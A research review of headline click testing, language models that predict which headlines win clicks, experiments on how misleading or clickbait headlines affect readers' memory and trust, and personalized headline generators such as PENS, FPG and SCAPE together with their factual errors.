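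In a rare comparison with a traditional newspaper, Shulman and colleagues analysed 7,371 headline tests that *The Washington Post* ran in 2021 and 2022, along with more than 22,000 from Upworthy. They scored each headline for simplicity and found that simpler headlines got slightly more clicks at both. The correlation between a headline's advantage in simplicity and its advantage in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy, as Gligorić and colleagues also found, but length made no clear difference at the *Post*.

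In a follow-up experiment, members of the public chose simple headlines more often and remembered their wording better. Professional journalists showed neither tendency. This may help explain why newsrooms test headlines, since journalists don't read them the way their audience does. Ordinary readers are no better at predicting which headline will win. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed significantly and asked which was catchier. The participants did not do significantly better than guessing.

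### Teaching software to pick the winner

Ye and colleagues also gave language models all the headlines from a test and asked which had the highest click-through rate. Random guessing succeeds 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 did no better, and GPT-4 was right 38% to 40% of the time. They then trained Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, on the results of about 12,000 tests, and it found the winner 46.86% of the time.

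They concluded that a model couldn't replace a live test but could give it a head start. Their method, LOLA, treats the model's forecast as the result of a small test already run. A predicted click rate of 1%, for example, might count as 1,000 imaginary showings with 10 clicks. The software then shows real readers whichever version could plausibly have the highest rate, updates the figures after each response, and gradually stops showing the weak versions. In simulations with Upworthy's data, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when few readers were available, and 4% to 5% more when there were many.

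Jung and An, who work at the company Sigmine, studied why models do so badly when simply asked to choose between headlines. They first asked Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which of two headlines it would click as a reader. Then they trained it on the click records and gave it the same pairs. The training data came from tests before October 2014, and the 2,892 test pairs came from later ones. They left out the months with faulty randomization.

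The model picked the winning headline in 53.7% of pairs when asked before training, and in 86.5% after training. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, picked the winner in 72.1% of pairs when asked.

In the version that scored 86.5%, the model was given up to eight headlines from the same test, labelled with letters, and predicted which one readers clicked most. Training adjusted the probability it gave each letter to match that headline's share of the clicks. If three headlines had click rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the targets were 25%, 25% and 50%. Jung and An had expected a second method, trained on the raw numbers of showings and clicks, to do better. It scored 87.4%, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and they reported that the method had failed by the standard they set in advance.

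Learning from clicks mattered most, and more elaborate prompting made little difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 71.2% even when shown the ten most similar pairs from the training data, with the answers. A statistical model that only counted words and two-word phrases got 69.4% after training on the same clicks. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the main one, reached 83.2%.

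Jung and An give an example in which both Opus and the untrained Qwen wrongly predicted which headline would get more clicks. The models chose "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", which names its subject and asks a lively question, over "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Readers clicked the second headline 1.20% of the time, more than four times the 0.27% rate for the first.

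Question marks account for some of these mistakes. The untrained Qwen favoured headlines that contained them, although readers clicked those less. Opus disfavoured them, as readers did, but less than half as strongly. After training on pairs of headlines, Qwen matched readers closely. Jung and An liken the untrained model's answers to stated preferences, as if it were describing what a reader ought to like. This is plausible, but they didn't survey anyone, so they can't show that real readers would state the same preferences.

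The 86.5% comes from pairs made up of the two most clearly different headlines in each test, and a third of the tests had no pair different enough to use. When the same trained model was asked to pick the best headline in every test, including the close ones, it succeeded 46.1% of the time, much like the Llama model that Ye and colleagues trained. No model could get near 100% on that task, because many of the recorded winners won by luck. The trained model also had an advantage because the test headlines came from the same site as its training headlines, only months later. How well it would do at another publisher is unknown.

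Jung and An also tested whether Qwen had memorized the winning headlines in training, since Upworthy published them online. They gave it the first half of each of 600 headlines and had it write the rest. It completed only one exactly, and reproduced winners no better than losers.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) reached a similar conclusion about untrained answers in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. The three Spotify researchers examined when a company could run an A/B test on language models instead of people. On Upworthy data, the models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect measured on human readers. Adjusting the answers with human results eliminated the difference. But the adjustment works only if the relationship between the model's answers and human behaviour stays the same, and checking that for a new kind of headline requires testing it on people.

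### What a reader's history adds

None of these models used information about the person clicking. The Upworthy archive records only totals for each version, so a model trained on it predicts what the audience as a whole preferred. To study individuals, Jung and An used MIND, a public dataset of news clicks that includes the headlines each reader had opened before. The task was to pick which of several articles the reader clicked, and random guessing would succeed 21.8% of the time.

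On a sample of 1,000 cases, Claude Sonnet got 28.7% right from the headlines alone, and a Qwen model trained on news clicks got 31.0%. Adding the reader's click history raised both scores by about nine points, to 38.1% and 40.2%. On a fresh sample of 3,000 cases, both with the history, Sonnet scored 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%. Training on clicks had given a large advantage on Upworthy headlines, but here an ordinary prompt that included the reader's history worked as well.

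This suggests that a general-purpose model can personalize a news feed to some extent without special training if it has the reader's history. It doesn't show that the model could tailor the wording of a headline. The MIND readers chose between different articles, so a history full of football would help a model predict a click on a football story, but wouldn't show whether that reader prefers headlines with numbers or headlines with questions. A recommender also chose which articles each reader saw, which limited what they could click, so MIND isn't a randomized experiment.

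### What the click record leaves out

Training a model to predict which headlines win clicks now takes few resources. The Upworthy data are free, a model with 0.6 billion parameters can run on a laptop, and Jung and An's method trains only a small add-on to the model. Upworthy could test only a few of the headlines its editors wrote, but a publisher with a trained model could score thousands before readers saw any. The publisher could also train a model to write headlines that score well.

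The click data don't record whether a headline was true. The archive has each article's opening sentence and a short excerpt, but not the full text or any rating of whether the headline matched it. The claim that only Yoko Ono stood between New York and catastrophe sounds exaggerated, but the archive shows only that it got 34 clicks. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often the winning headline was also the less faithful one. We can't tell from the features that win clicks either, because a gloomy headline with a number in it may be faithful to its article.

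Jung and An's models use even less information, since their only input is headlines. One of their methods deliberately excludes the article's appeal from the calculation, so that a headline isn't rated higher because the story is good.

Upworthy's editors read or watched each item before writing about it, and could reject a headline that went too far. The archive contains 78,232 versions that readers never saw, including drafts that writers didn't submit and proposals that editors rejected, but it doesn't record the reasons for rejection. If editors rejected some because they were too misleading to publish, that judgment is missing from the click data, and a model trained only on the tests can't learn it.

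## What misleading and sensational headlines do to readers

Click records show which headlines people opened, but not what they believed afterward. To measure this, psychologists give people the same article under different headlines and then question them about it.

### What people remember after reading the article

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied headlines that mislead without saying anything false. They gave 51 students at the University of Western Australia invented news stories about burglaries and deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a slight recent rise in the rate and a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw one about the recent rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards,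 students who had seen the matching headlines averaged 58% and the others 46%, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*.

Both groups had read the article. According to an account quoted by StatsChat (2014), a New Zealand statistics blog, details that matched the headline were also easier to remember than details that went against it. The misleading headline didn't distort the conclusions students drew from these factual stories, apparently because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct for it.

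The pattern reversed for opinion pieces, where the headline affected what people inferred but not what they remembered. Students who read a piece under a headline suggesting that genetically modified foods are dangerous predicted higher public-health costs from such foods than the text warranted. An opinion piece may contain nothing as definite as the burglary article's figures for readers to check a claim against.

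In a second experiment, 47 other students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, culprit or prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph sometimes referred to a different person from the one pictured. When the headline was about the culprit, students rated the faces of victims and prosecutors less favourably.

Ecker and colleagues give two reasons for these effects. People read the headline first, so it influences how they interpret the rest of the article, and they are then slow to revise that first impression in memory. The samples were small, so the 12-point gap in the quiz is only a rough estimate.

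"Number of Burglaries Going Up" would pass a simple check for faithfulness because the article reports a rise, but the headline emphasizes the wrong thing. A personalized headline also changes the emphasis, sometimes on purpose. "School swimming lessons to move while Harwick pool shuts for repairs" also leads with a minor detail, but it doesn't point readers away from the main story, so these experiments give no reason to think it would do the same harm.

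A larger experiment tested exaggeration. *Cosmopolitan* had published an article headed "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", based on research that found only a modest increase in risk. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* compared that headline with an accurate one and one phrased as a question. The researchers randomly assigned 629 American adults to see one of the three, either alone or above the article, which they had edited to describe the findings correctly. Everyone then answered three questions that tested whether they recognized facts from the article and three that tested comprehension, such as how much risk a man runs by drinking white wine with dinner every day.

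Reading the article as well as the headline raised recognition scores by 0.73 points out of 3 when the headline was accurate, by 0.67 when it was a question and by 0.01 when it was exaggerated. The scary headline may have stopped people learning from the text, but some of the missing gain probably reflects a higher starting point. Average recognition didn't differ significantly between the three headlines overall, so people who saw only the exaggerated one must have done comparatively well.

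The comparison among people who read the whole article is easier to interpret. Those who saw either kind of clickbait headline recognized fewer facts than those who saw the accurate one, but understood the article about equally well. Ecker's team found something similar with factual stories, where a bad headline harmed memory but not reasoning. The headline also did not change how much people thought their own wine-drinking put them at risk of skin cancer. In a follow-up with 1,674 people and three other news topics, those who read an accurate headline and the full article again recognized the most facts, and this time also had the best comprehension.

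Clickbait that is merely emotional may do less harm. In CSMaP's *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* (2020), New York University researchers reported that older people, Republicans and independents in their experiment were more drawn to clickbait. They found no evidence that assigning people to read such headlines reduced what they retained, lowered their trust in the media or made them more hostile to the other political party. This null result can't rule out small effects, but together with the burglary and wine experiments, it suggests that headlines harm readers' memory when they misstate facts or misdirect readers, and that an excitable tone alone matters less.

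### People who never open the article

In all the experiments where people read the article text, the researchers gave it to them. On a social media feed, most people don't open the article. Many share stories they haven't opened, and *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* found this more common with politically extreme content and with content that matched the user's own politics.

Other figures on headline-only reading measure different things. According to MIT Sloan, more than 90% of people read nothing beyond the headline when browsing social media. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on training people to spot clickbait, cites a figure of 40% for news readers who rarely get past the headline. The first figure describes behaviour in a feed and the second general habits, so they can both be right. Neither shows how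 many people took in the headline before moving on, and only those people could be misinformed by a misleading one.

Headlines on the largest stories could reach an enormous number of people, even if most barely glanced at them. MIT Sloan describes research on vaccine-related headlines that had a total of 2.7 billion views on Facebook. Posts flagged as misinformation accounted for 0.3% of those views, or about 8 million. A single *Chicago Tribune* headline got more than six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined. It began "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine" and went on to say that the US Centers for Disease Control was investigating why. More than a fifth of Facebook's American users saw it.

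The *Tribune* headline mentioned the doctor's death and a vaccination together without saying that one caused the other, and left readers to make the connection. Fact-checkers would have had trouble finding a false claim in it, yet the researchers judged it the most influential vaccine-sceptical headline in their data.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2021) describes a joke article whose headline seemed to lament the death of reading. Facebook users argued about this apparent lament in the comments, although the article was a few sentences about people who comment too hastily. Full Fact considers publishers more to blame than readers. It calls headlines that don't reflect the article "edlines", because an editor often writes them.

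Question headlines are particularly unhelpful to people who read only the headline, because a question doesn't contain the answer. In the wine experiment, the question headline led to the lowest comprehension, by about 0.2 points out of 3, and people who saw the question without the article did worst.

### Clickbait makes true stories less believable

Readers distrust headlines that look like clickbait, which gives them some defence but also leads them to doubt some true stories. *The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, November 2026) reports an online experiment in which 203 adults rated mock social media posts. The posts were either true or false, and were written in either a clickbait or a plain style. Every participant rated all four combinations, so differences between generous and harsh raters couldn't distort the comparison. For each post, participants said how likely they would be to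 like, comment on or share it, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

People were reluctant to interact with any of the posts, especially those in clickbait style. They rated clickbait posts as less truthful and credible than plain ones, and false posts as less truthful and credible than true ones. False content made people less inclined to like or comment, but not less inclined to share.

The paradox of the title is that clickbait style reduced the credibility of true posts more than that of false ones. One explanation is that people treat the style as a warning sign and discount good information along with bad. Another is that the false posts had less credibility to lose. For example, if a plain true post scored 5 out of 7 and a plain false one scored 3 (invented numbers), the true post would have further to fall. Either way, a publisher loses more credibility by using clickbait style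 for a true story than for a false one.

Participants who scored lower on a test of news media literacy (knowledge of how news is made and how to judge it) were more likely to find clickbait posts credible. Those who scored higher accounted for most of the drop in willingness to engage. A headline such as "Swimmers at risk under rusting roof at Harwick pool" might therefore put off the more news-literate readers while convincing others.

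Readers also distrust a headline less when they have seen it before. People rate statements as more likely to be true if they have already encountered them. *You won't believe it! Truth judgments for clickbait headlines* reports that this happens even with clickbait, although less than with ordinary statements. The evidence suggested that the effect is smaller more likely because clickbait claims are implausible than because people remember where they read them and make allowances.

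### Why people click on headlines they distrust

These findings seem to conflict with the Upworthy tests, in which vaguer headlines often got more clicks, but much of the conflict comes from the studies measuring different things. Vijaykumar's participants rated their willingness to like, comment and share, which other people can see. A click is private, takes a second and doesn't require belief, so somebody might click on the roof collapse story because it sounds unlikely.

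The two methods also measure different groups of readers. A credibility rating averages everyone who saw the post, whereas a click test depends on the one or two in a hundred who click. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two headlines, and the first gets 10 clicks and the second 15. The second wins with 50% more clicks, even if most of the 985 people who ignored it thought less of the newspaper. Both results would be correct, but the editor's dashboard would show only the clicks.

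People who respond to mock posts know that researchers are watching, so they may claim to be more discerning than they are in everyday life. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* looked at real behaviour instead. It coded 1,440 tweets from news organizations by hand for ten sensational features, then used software to repeat the analysis on 25,600. Tweets with more of these features had more favourites, the equivalent of likes, whereas people in the mock-post experiment said they would be less likely to "like" clickbait.

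These findings conflict, but the Twitter result is weaker evidence about style. The Twitter study compared tweets about different stories, and a dramatic story would attract both sensational wording and favourites. Totals also depend on how many people saw each tweet, and a few thousand enthusiasts can raise a count that doesn't show how everyone else reacted. A randomized experiment controls for all of this, but its setting is artificial.

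"Clickbait" covers headlines that work in different ways. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes research that separated "rage bait" from "information bait", which withholds the point to arouse curiosity. Rage bait posts were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts without clickbait. Information bait, such as a parent's promise to reveal what happened after enrolling young children in a COVID-19 vaccine trial, got fewer likes, shares and comments than other posts. A study that combined the two could find that clickbait increases engagement, reduces it or has no effect, depending on the mix.

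The Engaging News Project found a similar split in people's reactions to headlines. Question headlines drew the most negative reactions, especially on topics people already found unappealing. Headlines that point forward to something in the article, such as "This is what they found", drew no more negative reactions than traditional ones. Question headlines also tended to draw fewer clicks in Upworthy's tests and left people with the poorest understanding in the wine experiment. A publisher that stopped using them would probably please its readers and get more clicks.

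### Does clickbait cost publishers readers?

Publishers would have a selfish reason to avoid clickbait if it drove readers away, and there are signs that it annoys people. For a study described in AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026), 55 Australian adults collected 1,564 pieces of online content and identified 322 as false, misleading or untrustworthy. More than two-thirds of these were text, especially headlines seen on social media, and mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines were among the most common sources. The group was small and had been told to look for untrustworthy content, so the proportion is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary feed people would distrust. The study does show that people looking for misleading material blame established news organizations as well as hoaxers.

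Readers who are annoyed by headlines don't necessarily change their habits. In the Engaging News Project's experiment, people reacted more positively to an established news brand but expected to engage slightly more with a digital one. Facebook observed that readers left clickbait articles quickly, but a quick exit shows only that one article disappointed them. Upworthy's click rates fell as its style grew familiar, though Facebook also changed its feed around the same time. None of this evidence shows how many subscriptions a publisher loses, or how many readers leave for good.

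Even a slow loss of readers could matter. Suppose a site's withholding headlines get 210 clicks per 10,000 showings and its faithful ones would get 150. The withholding headlines get 40% more clicks, so they stay ahead until the audience has shrunk by 29%. If they drove away one regular reader in a thousand every day, and faithful headlines drove away none, daily clicks would fall below the faithful level after about eleven months. Total clicks since the start would take nearly two years to fall behind.

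An ordinary headline test would miss readers who have given up on the site, because they no longer see its headlines and so drop out of both the showings and the clicks. If the people who leave are the ones who dislike clickbait, the click-through rate could rise as the audience shrinks. To measure the loss, a publisher would have to randomly assign readers to see either faithful headlines or the headlines that win its usual tests for months, then count how many in each group were still visiting or paying at the end.

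## How headlines are personalized by machine, and where facts get lost

A personalized headline generator writes a separate headline for each reader, using the article and that reader's click history. Most research on these generators relies on a single dataset from 2021.

### The PENS dataset

In *PENS*, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2021) defined the task as taking the text of an article and the headlines a reader has clicked in the past, and writing the headline that reader would prefer. They proposed it partly to avoid clickbait, since headlines that match a reader's interests might attract clicks without sensational wording that risks misleading people.

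The data come from Microsoft News in June and July 2019. They cover 113,762 English articles and 500,000 visits to the home page by 445,765 anonymous users. Each record lists the articles on the page, the ones the user clicked, and the user's earlier clicks, about 75 on average.

These logs show which of Microsoft's headlines people clicked, but contain no personalized headlines to compare a system's output with. Ao and colleagues therefore asked 103 college students, all native English speakers, to write them. Each student looked through 1,000 headlines and marked at least 50 as interesting, and these served as a click history. The student then read 200 other articles without their headlines and wrote a preferred headline for each. The students wrote more than 20,000 headlines, an average of four per article. Professional editors removed any that contained factual errors, didn't match the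 article, or were much too long or short.

Students may write headlines that differ from the ones they would click, and marking 50 headlines for a research project is closer to a stated preference than to a habit. But Ao and colleagues thought it infeasible to run a live A/B test for every model, so a system scores well on PENS if its headlines share many words with the students'. *PerSEval* (2024) found no comparable dataset for evaluating personalization, and *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) calls PENS the standard benchmark. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (October 2026) still treated the students' headlines as the correct answers.

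### How clicks steer the words

The generators in *PENS* have one part that represents the reader and another that writes the headline. The first part, the user encoder, turns each headline the reader has clicked into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for headlines on similar subjects. It then combines these vectors into a single user vector. Ao and colleagues trained the encoder to predict clicks and left it unchanged afterwards.

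The second part reads the article and writes the headline one word at a time. At each step it can take a word from its general vocabulary or copy one from the article. The probability that the next word is w is

P(w) = p × V(w) + (1 − p) × A(w)

Here V(w) is the probability of choosing w from the vocabulary, and A(w) is the share of the model's attention that falls on w in the article. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model relies on its vocabulary rather than on copying. The user vector can change the model's initial state, the attention A, or p. Ao and colleagues tried all three with six user encoders, and changing the attention worked best with most encoders.

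Personalization can remove an article's main subject from its headline. In an example from work on FPG, a later system, the article was about a round played by the golfer Justin Rose, but the reader had clicked on many stories about Tiger Woods. The personalized headline left out Rose.

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the article names both men, p is 0.2, and neither name is likely to come from the general vocabulary (all the numbers here are invented). Without the user vector, 50% of the attention falls on "Rose" and 20% on "Woods". The next word is then "Rose" with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and "Woods" with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If the user vector shifts the attention to 25% for "Rose" and 45% for "Woods", the probabilities become 20% and 36%. "Woods" is now more likely regardless of who played the round, because the formula has no term for that.

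### Training without personalized headlines

Since the logs contain no personalized headlines, developers have to train on substitutes. Ao and colleagues first trained their model to reproduce the ordinary headlines of news articles. FPG's developers trained it on the ordinary headlines of stories a reader had clicked, as if they had been written for that reader. They kept only stories that few people had clicked, because a click on a popular story is weak evidence of a personal interest.

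Even so, clicked headlines are a poor substitute for headlines written for each reader. If a parent and a retired engineer both click "Harwick pool to shut for eight months after engineers find rust in roof", the model is trained to produce that same headline for both. It can learn which readers click which headlines, but its training data has no examples of one story worded differently for different readers.

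Ao and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote headlines and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. Each headline's score was the average of three others, for personalization, fluency and agreement with the article. For personalization, they turned the headline into a vector and took its dot product with the user vector, which is high when the headline resembles the reader's past clicks. For agreement with the article, they measured how many words and phrases the headline shared with each sentence of the article, and averaged the three best matches.

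The personalized models did better on the students' headlines. On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, the best scored 28.0, against 19.9 and 20.6 for two unpersonalized models. Some of this gain may come from differences in the models' rewards rather than from personalization. Ao and colleagues say that the reward for covering the article helps explain why their models' headlines contained details that one of the unpersonalized models omitted.

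A pair of headlines presented as a success also raises doubts. The article was about Venezuelans hurrying into Peru before new entry rules took effect. One reader, whose listed clicks were about football matches involving Peru, got "Peru has stricter entry requirements for escaping Venezuelans on that influx". Another, who had clicked on stories about refugees, got "Stricter entry requirements on Venezuelan migrants and refugees". The first headline mentions Peru, but a football fan has no obvious interest in its border policy. The second reader had written a headline about the danger and discrimination migrants face, neither of which the generated headline mentions.

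A better test would compare the headline generated for one student with the headlines other students wrote for the same article. If it resembled theirs as closely as it resembled that student's own, the model would just be producing better headlines for everyone. Ao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Why similarity to past clicks conflicts with faithfulness

The personalization score doesn't depend on the article, so a headline copied from the reader's history would score very well whatever the new article was about. Faithfulness is judged only against the article. A headline can do well on both measures if the article contains something the reader has followed before, as it does for the Harwick parent who has been reading about school swimming. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the personalization score is to add something from the reader's history that the article doesn't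 support.

Headlines in the PENS dataset average about ten words, which leaves little room for both personalization and accuracy. A word added to suit the reader often replaces one needed to convey the facts.

Word overlap with the article is weak protection against factual errors. If a model copies a ten-word sentence from the article and changes one name, the overlap falls by only a tenth, although the headline may now be false. If the new name raises the personalization score by more than that, training will favour the false headline. Ao and colleagues recognized the problem and called for work on improving personalization while keeping headlines factual.

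Rewarding a generator for factual quality was not enough to make its headlines faithful. *Put Your Voice on Stage* (2023) introduced PNG, a generator whose rewards covered factual, personal and linguistic quality. *Panoramic Interests* (Lian, Ao and colleagues, 2025) compared the main systems, and PNG scored 51.2 out of 100 for faithfulness, about the same as the original PENS models.

### How FPG tries to keep the facts

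FPG, short for Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation, dates from 2023. Its first change was to give past clicks more weight if they are relevant to the new article. In simplified form, let cᵢ be the vector for the reader's i-th clicked headline and sᵢ its similarity to the article. The weights and the user vector are then

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

u = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ

Suppose a reader has clicked on a Tiger Woods story, a basketball report and a recipe, whose similarities to an article about golf are 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 84%, 11% and 4%. The recipe now has almost no influence on the golf headline, but the Woods story has more than before because it is the most relevant click. Relevance weighting can keep out unrelated interests, but it can't by itself stop Woods from displacing Rose.

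FPG's other change addresses this with contrastive learning, which trains a model by having it tell good examples from bad ones. A standard loss function for this purpose is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) ÷ ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here, z is the vector for the article, z⁺ is the vector for a faithful headline, and each zₖ⁻ is the vector for an unfaithful one. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Training adjusts the model to minimize L.

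For example, suppose a faithful headline names Rose, an unfaithful one names Woods, and τ is 0.1. If the model rates both headlines as equally similar to the article, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity is 0.8 for the Rose headline and 0.6 for the Woods headline, the loss falls to 0.13. Training to lower this loss therefore teaches the model to separate headlines that differ by a single name, which measures of word overlap barely distinguish.

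### What the scores show

In its developers' tests, FPG scored 89.26 out of 100 on FactCC, a classifier that judges whether a sentence agrees with a document. The earlier personalized models scored about 50 to 53. These scores alone do not show that personalization made the earlier headlines inaccurate or that FPG fixed the problem.

Most of FPG's apparent gain probably came from starting with a better language model. In the same comparison, BART, a language model trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained to write headlines, scored 86.67 without any information about the reader. That was 22 to 34 points above the older unpersonalized models, which scored 53 to 65. Among the older models, the personalized ones scored only 0 to 15 points below the unpersonalized ones.

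FPG also did little personalizing. Its headlines averaged 2.88 on a measure of similarity to the reader's past clicks, compared with 2.72 for BART and 3.93 for the most personalized model. FPG's gain over BART was about 13% of the most personalized model's gain. These results show that a good model can adapt headlines slightly and remain faithful, but they don't show that it could adapt them much more and remain as faithful.

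However, a score of 3.93 may not be a good target, because the measure scores headlines on how closely they resemble past clicks, whether or not the article supports them. An incorrect headline about Woods could therefore score higher than a correct one about Rose. Such mistakes may account for part of the most personalized model's lead.

FactCC was trained mostly on sentences that its developers had automatically altered, for instance by swapping names or numbers, so it is best suited to finding contradictions. It would probably pass headlines with a misleading emphasis, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up", and headlines that withhold the main point. It might also pass a headline about Woods if the article mentioned him only in passing.

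The classifier can also fail on long articles because its underlying model processes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The average PENS article has 549 words. Unless someone splits a long article into parts, the classifier never processes the end. The Harwick story mentions the swimming lessons only at the end, so the classifier might reject an accurate personalized headline about them for lack of evidence.

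### Starting from the article

A safer method is to personalize only with material from the article. In *Generating User-Engaging News Headlines* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023), one model lists the article's main phrases, about ten on average. A second picks the phrases that best match the reader's history, and a third writes a headline around them. In the paper's example, the article is about a restaurant owner who served the Pope in New York, and a reader who often clicks on stories about the Upper East Side gets the headline "An Upper East Side Restaurant Owner Serves the Holy Father". For the Harwick parent, the same method would probably choose the phrase "school swimming lessons".

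This makes a headline less likely to name Melania Trump or Tiger Woods when the article doesn't mention them. It doesn't ensure that the chosen phrase is important enough to lead the headline. The Harwick article also mentions the rust, so the headline could still be "Swimmers at risk under rusting roof at Harwick pool".

The test design favoured the method. Cai and colleagues had no real reader data, so they invented readers with one to five interests and gave each a history of about 15 articles. They then chose an article that contained one of those interests. This is reasonable, since they argue that personalizing a headline only works when the story fits the reader. But a news site sometimes has to show people stories outside their usual interests, and an ordinary headline may be best for those.

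### False interests from accidental clicks

All these systems treat a click as a sign of interest. But people also click by accident, because a headline misled them, or because a story is being widely discussed. *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined one randomly chosen Microsoft News user and found that 28% of that user's clicks led to less than 10 seconds of reading.

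These clicks can put false statements in headlines. One reader had briefly opened a story about a wooden sculpture of Melania Trump. PNG then gave an article on when US social security benefits could be cut the headline "Possible impact of Melania Trump's social security reductions". The same reader had also opened a story about the basketball player Stephen Curry. For an article about claims by the sports commentator Stephen A. Smith, PNG generated a headline in which Curry responded to them.

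Liu and colleagues' system, PHG-DIF, filters the reader's click history before using it. It ignores clicks on the most popular stories, on the grounds that these reveal little about individual taste. It then builds three profiles of the reader, from the last 30 clicks, the last week's clicks, and the articles the reader spent longer than average on. A separate classifier estimates whether a new article is breaking news. If it is, the system relies less on the reader's history and copies more from the article.

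For the social security article, PHG-DIF produced "Exploring implications of Trump's proposed social security cuts". Liu and colleagues mark this headline as correct, and it is better than the one that blamed Melania Trump. But the original headline doesn't mention either Trump, so PHG-DIF's version is faithful only if the article describes such a proposal.

PHG-DIF's measured gains were small. It scored 24.33 on ROUGE-1, compared with 24.01 for GTP, the strongest competitor, and 23.24 for PNG. Without its breaking-news classifier, it still scored 24.29. The reference headlines used for scoring also reflected users' real preferences only indirectly. Language models drafted more than 40,000 headlines, another model discarded the worst, and human annotators chose the one that seemed to fit each user's history. The 1,000 users whose histories guided these choices never saw the headlines.

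Five graduate students judged headlines personalized for them. They ranked four systems on 20 articles each, with 1 as the best rank. PHG-DIF and GTP practically tied on agreement with the article, with average ranks of 1.62 and 1.68. PNG came last at 3.68, behind an unpersonalized model at 3.02, and the students also found its headlines much less attractive than those from PHG-DIF or GTP. With only five judges this is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers may dislike headlines personalized at the expense of the facts.

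Reading time is an imperfect filter because people also leave short, useful notices quickly. It works better against clickbait. If a misleading headline gets a click and the reader leaves at once, a system that ignores reading time records an interest in the subject and may then write more misleading headlines about it.

### Personalizing the style

Two people who follow the same subjects may like different kinds of headline. SCAPE, a system built by Lian and colleagues, is designed to learn a reader's preferences in both subject and style. A language model describes the subject and style of each headline in the reader's history. SCAPE combines the reader's lasting and recent preferences into a user vector, and adds it to the numbers that represent each word as it writes the headline. In the paper's example, one reader seems to prefer questions, while another prefers numbered lists and short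 exclamations.

SCAPE scored 92.36 for faithfulness and FPG scored 89.55 in the same tests. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given only instructions, scored 90.11, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 88.67. This again suggests that faithfulness depends more on a capable language model than on a special personalization method.

The evidence that SCAPE suits readers better is weaker. Lian and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each generated headline or the original better fitted the reader's clicks. They swapped the order of the headlines and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, which reduces bias from the order. But the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which had also described the headlines' styles for SCAPE, so it could easily favour headlines that reflect its own descriptions. In the same test, GPT-4o also personalized better than FPG.

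Matching a reader's preferred style can also make a headline less informative. Someone who often clicks on questions might get "Is Harwick pool safe?", which leaves out both the closure and the engineers' finding but would pass a faithfulness check because it contains nothing false. In the wine experiment, people who saw the question headline had the poorest comprehension, so it may be better for a newspaper not to give readers question headlines just because they click on them.

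Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, use one guide model to favour engaging features and another to penalize clickbait style while a language model writes. Their system doesn't tailor headlines to individuals, but a personalized generator could use the same method. It would help with teasing and exaggeration more than with factual errors, since a headline can be wrong without sounding like clickbait, as in "Possible impact of Melania Trump's social security reductions".

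### When language models know the reader

Developers can personalize headlines with current language models by putting the reader's history in the prompt and asking for a suitable headline, without a special user encoder. This approach often still assumes that clicks show interest. The prompt in *Not All Is Lost* (2026) describes a click as positive interest and a skip as negative interest, but readers sometimes click by mistake or skip stories they have already read elsewhere.

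A "personalized headline" can also mean one tailored to its writer. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) uses a history of headlines that a person wrote and has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well a new headline matches that person's preferences. This suits a journalist who wants help writing in a consistent style. A high score doesn't show that a reader would find the headline useful, and the model isn't prompted to check whether it is true.

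Personal information can make language models less accurate even on questions unrelated to the person. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call an error personalization-induced if the model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. They paired 500 users' chat histories with factual questions that were on similar subjects but couldn't be answered from the histories. Across three models and four ways of adding the history, the share of correct answers ranged from 9% to 40%. Using more of the history made the results worse.

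These figures exaggerate the ordinary risk. Sun and colleagues deliberately picked questions that would be easy to confuse with the chat history, and instructed the model to answer from the relevant history, which didn't contain the answer. A model writing a headline at least has the article to work from. Still, the conditions resemble the Rose example, in which the reader had clicked on golf stories about a different player.

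In a further simulation, larger language models taught small ones that played students. Students whose teachers had the personal history gave fewer correct answers at the end, with an average drop of 10.5%. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how much a human reader would be misled.

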